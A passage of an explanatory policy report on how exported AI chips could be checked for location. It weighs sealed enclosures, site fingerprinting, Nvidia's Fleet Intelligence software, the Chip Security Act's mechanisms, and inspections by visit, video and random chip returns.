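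Cooling is a major obstacle, because one Nvidia B200 chip can produce 1,200 watts of heat. Air holes would give an attacker a way in, so *Technical Options* suggests passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could pass its heat to another loop outside. O'Gara and colleagues note that existing protections against tampering have not been extensively tested with high-performance AI chips.

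The need for repairs is a reason to keep enclosures small. If 5% of chips fail in a year, a sealed rack of 72 has a 97.5% chance of losing at least one, and will lose between three and four on average. Opening the rack would erase its keys, and a trusted person would have to inspect it, seal it and load new keys. Alternatively, the rack could include spare chips, and the failed ones could stay inside. According to *Technical Options*, this should work better in racks like Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where data pass from chip to chip and one failure disrupts the routes.

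Large enclosures are easier to add to existing equipment, while new chip designs spread slowly. *Technical Options* estimates that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. An enclosure that fits a standard rack could be in use sooner, but breaking into it would give an attacker many chips at once.

The best sealed security processors on sale have the top rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, though an attack did defeat an older IBM model. *Technical Options* still says that a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

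Even a perfect enclosure does not detect being moved unless it also contains a movement sensor or has to find an anchor. Without either, someone could fly a sealed rack from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen with its walls and keys intact. The exception is an enclosure that is part of the building. *Technical Options* mentions a whole data centre as the extreme case. If the sensing wires ran through the walls, floor and doors of a server hall, nobody could remove a rack without breaking the seal or using a door.

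But technicians also have to use that door, so the system needs to distinguish a repair from a removal. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and use cameras and seals that show when someone has opened them. These are cheaper than an enclosure that destroys its keys, but they only produce evidence of tampering, so a chip keeps running until an inspector examines the evidence and somebody acts on it.

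### Recognising the building

The last method needs no special device in the building. When an inspector approves the installation, each chip records a profile of its surroundings, including which machines share its network, how quickly they respond, and small fluctuations in the power supply. The chip later compares new readings with the profile and stops if they differ too much.

Most of these readings are easy to copy. The owner controls the network names, the addresses and the power supply, and can reproduce the delay of a kilometre of cable with a kilometre of fibre on a spool. The owner also has plenty of time to record the readings at the original site before moving anything.

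Some electrical features are harder to imitate, but they belong to the circuit board rather than the building. Engineers can recognise a board by measuring how its power wiring responds at different frequencies, and the response changes if somebody alters the board. This could detect tampering but not relocation, because the board and its wiring travel with the chip.

Repairs cause false alarms because a new switch, cable or power supply changes the profile. The chip could tolerate larger differences, but that would make imitation easier. If the owner can record a new profile after each repair, the owner can also move the chip to Shenzhen and record a new profile there. To prevent this, an inspector would have to approve every significant change to the network.

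Moving the entire installation may not change the profile. If the owner takes the switches, cables and power equipment along with the servers and reconnects them in the same way, the chip gets nearly the same readings as before. Adding secret keys to the neighbouring machines would prevent imitation, but that is another form of pairing.

### Who vouches for the anchor

Several of these designs can run for months or years without outside contact, but not all of them can then enforce a country rule.

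| Design | Outside contact while running | Who vouches for the location |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing with a board, a rack or other chips | None | Nobody |
| On-site anchor | None until its certificate expires | The inspector who fixed it |
| 5G CATS | Constant | The phone company and the verifier |
| Sealed server or rack | None | Nobody |
| Sealed server hall | None between inspections | Whoever sealed it and controls the doors |
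| Recognition of the site | None | The owner, who can copy the readings |

For an isolated site, an anchor is the most practical choice. Someone trustworthy still has to visit the building, because the anchor cannot establish its own position when it arrives. The owner is the wrong person to do this. A landlord who rents out the server hall is more independent but wants to keep the tenant. The chip manufacturer also has an interest, since it wants to sell more chips, but it can send staff, as DMG MORI does for its machine tools.

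A phone company has a reason to be honest because it could lose its licence. But Rajaraman and colleagues also allow independent "neutral hosts" to run the cell, and a smuggler who can set up a false customer might also set up a small network operator. A regulator would have to find out who really controlled that operator.

For agreements between rival states, international inspectors could install the anchors. Scher and Thiergart would already send such inspectors to count chips and set up cameras. The inspectors would also need to trust the factory, because a hidden copy of an anchor's key would defeat the system before their first visit. Petrie and colleagues think random inspections and other measures could protect the supply chain for the enclosures and processors they propose in their *Interim Report*.

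Anchors would reduce the number of visits. An isolated site whose chips have 30-day leases needs 61 visits in five years, and the inspector has to check every chip. With an anchor and a one-year certificate, it would need five, mainly to examine the anchor and its seals. However, more would be lost if the anchor failed to detect a move. An owner who defeated the anchor's movement sensor the day after a visit could run all of the site's chips in Shenzhen for almost a year.

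## What do present products, inspections and bills rely on?

Companies and governments already check where some AI chips are, and the US Congress is close to requiring such checks. All the arrangements in use or under debate depend on information from outside the chip, and none relies on a chip to work out its own location or enforce a country rule by itself.

| Arrangement | Outside information it uses | Status in early December 2026 |
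|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's fleet software | Delays in messages to Nvidia's servers, and reports from the host | In use, and soon compulsory for some foreign customers |
| On-site inspection | What an inspector sees and tests in the building | In use |
| Video inspection | Pictures from cameras in the building | In use for nuclear sites, proposed for chips |
| Random return | The arrival of a named chip at an embassy by a deadline | Proposed |
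| Company statement | The company's own records and staff | An option in the Chip Security Act |

### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service for monitoring data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a software agent on each host computer, and the agent sends data such as power use, temperature and errors to an online portal that Nvidia runs. The agent can read a GPU's settings but cannot change them. Nvidia said that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, no kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely) and no backdoor (a hidden way around its security).

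The portal can group GPUs by "compute zone", meaning machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. If the customer chooses the zone when enrolling a machine, the zone is only the customer's claim about its location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* nevertheless concluded from these zones that the software can detect where the hardware is. The delay in messages to servers run by Nvidia is better evidence. According to The Standard, an Nvidia official told Reuters that this would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services do. That level of reliability is modest, because a visitor to a website can easily fake the location it estimates.

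Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026 and supports three generations of chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia's customer guide *RPM Installation* limits attestation to Blackwell and newer chips, so for Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, Nvidia has to rely on what the host reports. The agent's source code is public, which lets customers check what it sends but also lets a dishonest customer write a version that sends something else.

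Even on a Blackwell chip, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be only if the chip itself has to sign each timed answer. TecnoAndroid points out that Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a relay would defeat the software.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. They are to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia as saying that the software already covers more than 100,000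 GPUs and that the company will keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Fleet Intelligence covers roughly a quarter as many chips, and so far only customers who wanted it have installed it.

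Making the software compulsory means that a neocloud that stops reporting has broken its terms, and Nvidia can refuse to sell it more chips. If the software were optional, a customer could remove it without doing anything wrong. To notice that a chip has stopped reporting, Nvidia needs a list of the chips it expects to hear from. The requirement does not cover a smuggler who buys through a shell company that is not a neocloud.

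### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a full text of the Chip Security Act on 28 June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip had gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the department names.

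Any of these would count as a mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the department considers reliable
- timed messages between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- any other method, or combination of methods, that the department thinks can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

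A physical check can be enough if the department accepts it. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The amendment uses "attestation" to mean a company's statement, which no chip signs. An American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

The Act would not require chips to shut themselves down. Under Huizenga's text, the Act may not be read as directing the department to require anything that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device work only in certain places, so the term covers a chip that enforces a country rule itself. The Act also would not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so manufacturers would not have to add radios, gyroscopes or sealed enclosures.

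Supporters sometimes overstate this protection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The wording is weaker than a ban because it only states what the Act does not direct the department to do, and another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched.

The deadlines are long for a fast-moving industry. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. It would then have until two years after the Act became law to assess possible improvements, and up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law in December 2026, those improvements might not arrive until December 2030, nearly a chip's working lifetime later. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims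 any legal experience, objects to the similar deadlines in the March version. The deadlines are only maximums, as Rehman acknowledges, so the department could move faster.

The department could also waive the requirements. It would first have to find, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, and give Congress 30 days' notice with figures to support the decision.

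### How far the bill has got

Supporters introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records a vote of 42 to 0.

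In July, Senate leaders were preparing to include the Chip Security Act in a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). The defence bill was stalled because Democrats had just voted against starting debate on it. By 11 November the Senate's defence bill included the act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

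The two chambers then had to agree on a single defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who said that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act on 3 December, and that the bill had changed very little. Nobody had yet published the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

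### Reporting a chip or stopping it

The same measurement, such as a late reply from a landmark, can trigger a required report or make a chip stop itself. Under a reporting rule, the chip fails open, because it keeps running while somebody decides what to do. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia could not switch off a GPU that its fleet data showed was in China, though the data might help explain how the GPU got there.

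The reporting duty has become weaker in the bill's text. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the bill as introduced in 2025 would have required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under Huizenga's 2026 text, the department's final rule "may" require a report to BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, but the owner would first get a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, published in early December, still describes a duty to notify the government, so the strength of the duty depends on the final wording.

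A false alarm costs much less under a reporting rule. Suppose that a site has 10,000 chips, each chip makes one check a day, and one check in a thousand fails for innocent reasons. That gives ten failures a day. If the owner may repeat a failed check before reporting it, and failures are independent, the expected number of reports is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.01 a day,

or one every 100 days. Under a stopping rule, an innocent fault that lasts longer than the permitted retries shuts down a paying customer's work.

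Reports do little to help recover chips, because American officials cannot enter a data centre in Shenzhen, but they can help prevent the next shipment. The 27 Earthmade servers cost $7.6 million, while prosecutors value the whole alleged scheme at more than $300 million. A warning after an early shipment of that size could have prevented most of the later shipments if someone at BIS had read it and acted within weeks.

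### Visiting a site with no network

An inspector can visit an isolated data centre, which timed messages cannot reach. Avellar and Grunewald describe how a visit could go. The owner first submits the export licence, a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. The inspector then chooses a random sample of chips, finds them in the racks, compares their serial numbers with the list and photographs them.

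The sample can be small if much of the equipment is missing. If a fraction *q* of the chips is missing, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all present is about (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 10% missing, an inspector needs to check 29 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. With 1% missing, the inspector needs to check 299. A visit is therefore good at detecting the removal of many servers but can easily miss the loss of a few.

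This arithmetic holds only if the inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that defendants showed inspectors non-working replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. They also allege that the replicas carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The Indian Express has since reported that a contractor in the case pleaded guilty, but his plea does not prove the charges against the other defendants.

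Better inspections could defeat that trick. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone present, looking for tampered labels and testing whether the machines work. The strongest test they mention is to switch on a chip and have it sign a statement of its identity. A replica cannot do that, and a real chip borrowed from somewhere else would sign with the wrong serial number. The inspector should also time the signature to rule out a hidden connection to the real chip.

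Whether an inspection is announced matters as much as how it is done, because an owner who knows the date can fly the missing servers back for it. Rehman objects that the Act requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced. The objection is fair, though the Commerce Department could require random, unannounced audits in its rules.

Unannounced visits also have to be frequent enough. If each site has a 20% chance of a visit in any year, independently of other years, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of going five years without one. More visits would require more inspectors, but Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS is short of money and staff, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They suggest using private auditors accredited by BIS, but no accreditation system exists yet.

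In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the facilities that Iraq had declared, which is partly why it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. Chip inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because a diverted chip leaves an empty space in a known building, whereas finding a secret plant means searching a whole country. The empty space is evidence only if the inspector has a reliable record of which chips should be there.

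### Watching by video

Cameras reduce how much auditors have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between fixed cameras that watch a server hall continuously and a walkthrough, in which an employee carries a camera and follows an auditor's instructions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses fixed cameras. A site isolated from outside networks would need an external connection for the video, but that connection would not have to be linked to the chips.

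A camera can sign its pictures with its own key, which shows that they come from that camera but not where the camera is or whether the room in front of it is the right one. An owner could build a matching room in Shenzhen or use the latest software to generate a convincing live picture of one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. The code serves as a nonce, so it proves that the video is live, but not which country it comes from.

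Several measures would make deception harder. Each fixed camera could be placed in view of another, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other. Laser scanners could also monitor the space around the racks, as they do around some nuclear material, so that a cheater would have to fool both the cameras and the scanners. If an inspector installed and sealed this equipment, it would work much like an on-site anchor, except that a person would have to watch the pictures and react.

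### Calling chips back at random

Avellar and Grunewald also propose bringing the chip to the inspector:

1. BIS keeps a register of chips and their owners, and picks serial numbers at random.
2. It orders the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours.
3. Staff there check that each chip is the right one and send it back.
4. If a chip is late, missing or altered, BIS investigates or sends inspectors.

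The deadline sets only a very loose limit on how far away a chip could have been. An airliner flying at 900 km an hour covers 21,600 km in 24 hours, more than halfway round the world, and the flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. A smuggler would have to remove the chip, get it across two borders and deliver it within a day or two, but meeting the deadline would not show that the chip was in Malaysia when the order came. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, whose records could reveal where the parcel started, but a smuggler could still carry the chip to Kuala Lumpur by hand and post it there.

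Returns therefore work best in batches. Someone could carry one chip back in a suitcase, but 29 chips recalled on the same morning would be much harder to return unnoticed.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that random returns are practical because they would add only a small fraction to the work sites already do to replace chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 2,000 such chips would replace about nine a year.

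The figure is evidence that technicians know how to swap a GPU, but the rest of the argument depends on how many chips BIS asks for. A small fraction of the nine normal swaps is one or two chips. If every chip from the site is in Shenzhen, a single request may be enough to expose the owner. If only 10% are missing, one request has a 10% chance of naming a missing chip, and a 95% chance of naming at least one takes 29 requests, more than three times the normal number of swaps. That is only 1.5% of the site's chips, though, and BIS could lend replacements from a reserve, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest. The 0.45% is a rough estimate, because it corresponds to only about five replacements a year.

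Newer hardware may be less convenient to send. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, two GPUs share a board with another processor, so an owner would have to send all three. The embassy would also need secure storage and equipment to switch on the chip and check its signature, since a smuggler could send a replica or swap serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

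For an isolated site, returns have the advantage that no outsider enters the building and no line leaves it.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and timed messages. In their view, a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed messages currently pass. The others all fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

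This conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald, who rate the effectiveness of random returns as high. Random returns appear to be what CSET calls mail-in inspections. The disagreement probably depends on how the returned chip is checked, because a return is weak evidence if an embassy only reads the sticker and much stronger if it tests the chip's signature and traces the parcel.

Feldgoise and his colleagues also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. CSET's *export controls* page concludes that the best system would probably use timed messages, supplemented by a few physical inspections.

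Simulating millions of combinations of assumed costs and detection rates cannot establish that the assumed ranges are right. The result is also no help at an isolated site, where timed messages detect nothing at any price. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance corresponds to a round trip of about 0.3 milliseconds over fibre, so achieving this accuracy would require a landmark very close to the chip.

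Feldgoise does not expect any method to end smuggling. He told Tavenner that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

### Security holes and lost sales

Nvidia's slogan in this dispute is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is that any feature that lets an authority check a chip could also let an attacker in. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could build location checks without weakening its products, according to The Standard. A read-only program is less dangerous than a kill switch, because someone who hijacked its data could not use it to halt a data centre. But a program on every host that connects to an outside server gives attackers another target, and a database showing where such valuable chips are would interest thieves as well as regulators.

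The industry also disputes whether the checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review and notes that he had nothing in writing. Foster co-sponsors the bill and so is not neutral, but Nvidia's announcement of 30 November supports him. Nvidia cannot easily claim that location checks are infeasible while making location software compulsory for foreign customers, though it can still doubt how well the checks would withstand a determined cheat.

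Lost sales are harder to assess. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions, to keep their technology from China's military. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts, and he fears that chip buyers will do the same. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

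The satellite case is a reasonable warning, but the 1998 rules restricted sales, whereas a location check attaches a condition to a sale that goes ahead. Huawei's figures are for China, where the United States had already restricted sales of the best American chips, so they give little evidence of whether a buyer in Malaysia would refuse an Nvidia chip because it came with a location check.

Supporters expect the checks to increase exports. The Act would require the Commerce Department to report on whether chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries under looser rules. Such a change would benefit honest buyers, but under Huizenga's text the department would have to make recommendations only if it had any.

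### Surveillance and weak evidence of use

Foreign owners may not want the American government to know where their computers are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies, rather than the government, would show that their chips were in permitted places, and that on-site audits would protect isolated sites. But Huizenga's text would also allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. Chips that check their own distance could reduce the need for such a record, but BIS would have nothing to audit if a chip only checked itself. The text would also require the department to prioritize confidentiality when it considers later improvements, and to be flexible in countries with strict data laws.

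Knowing a chip's location also does little to identify who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Even a perfect distance bound would be the same in both cases. This seriously limits what location checks can achieve, but chips that have physically left Singapore still matter.

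The United States has begun to regulate remote use separately. Commerce Department rules on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. Two days earlier, according to The Standard, the department announced limits on sending advanced chips to parts of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had used data centres to train AI models. A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Kuala Lumpur, but officials have to decide whether it should be allowed there.

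### China's response to Nvidia

The American demand for location checks has also brought Nvidia under scrutiny in China. By December 2025, the country's top cybersecurity regulator had summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security. Nvidia strongly denied that they did, according to The Standard.

A buyer cannot easily verify a denial, because they cannot inspect all of a chip's circuits and firmware. Nvidia's decision to publish the agent's code lets outsiders check that program, but not the chip it runs on. A customer who distrusts the agent can leave it out where it is optional.

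The suspicion affected legal sales as well as smuggling. That month President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200 to China, and foreign-policy experts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy it. According to Eastland, Nvidia said a year later that it had stopped selling licensed H200s there, though other disputes between the two governments may have mattered more than fear of backdoors.
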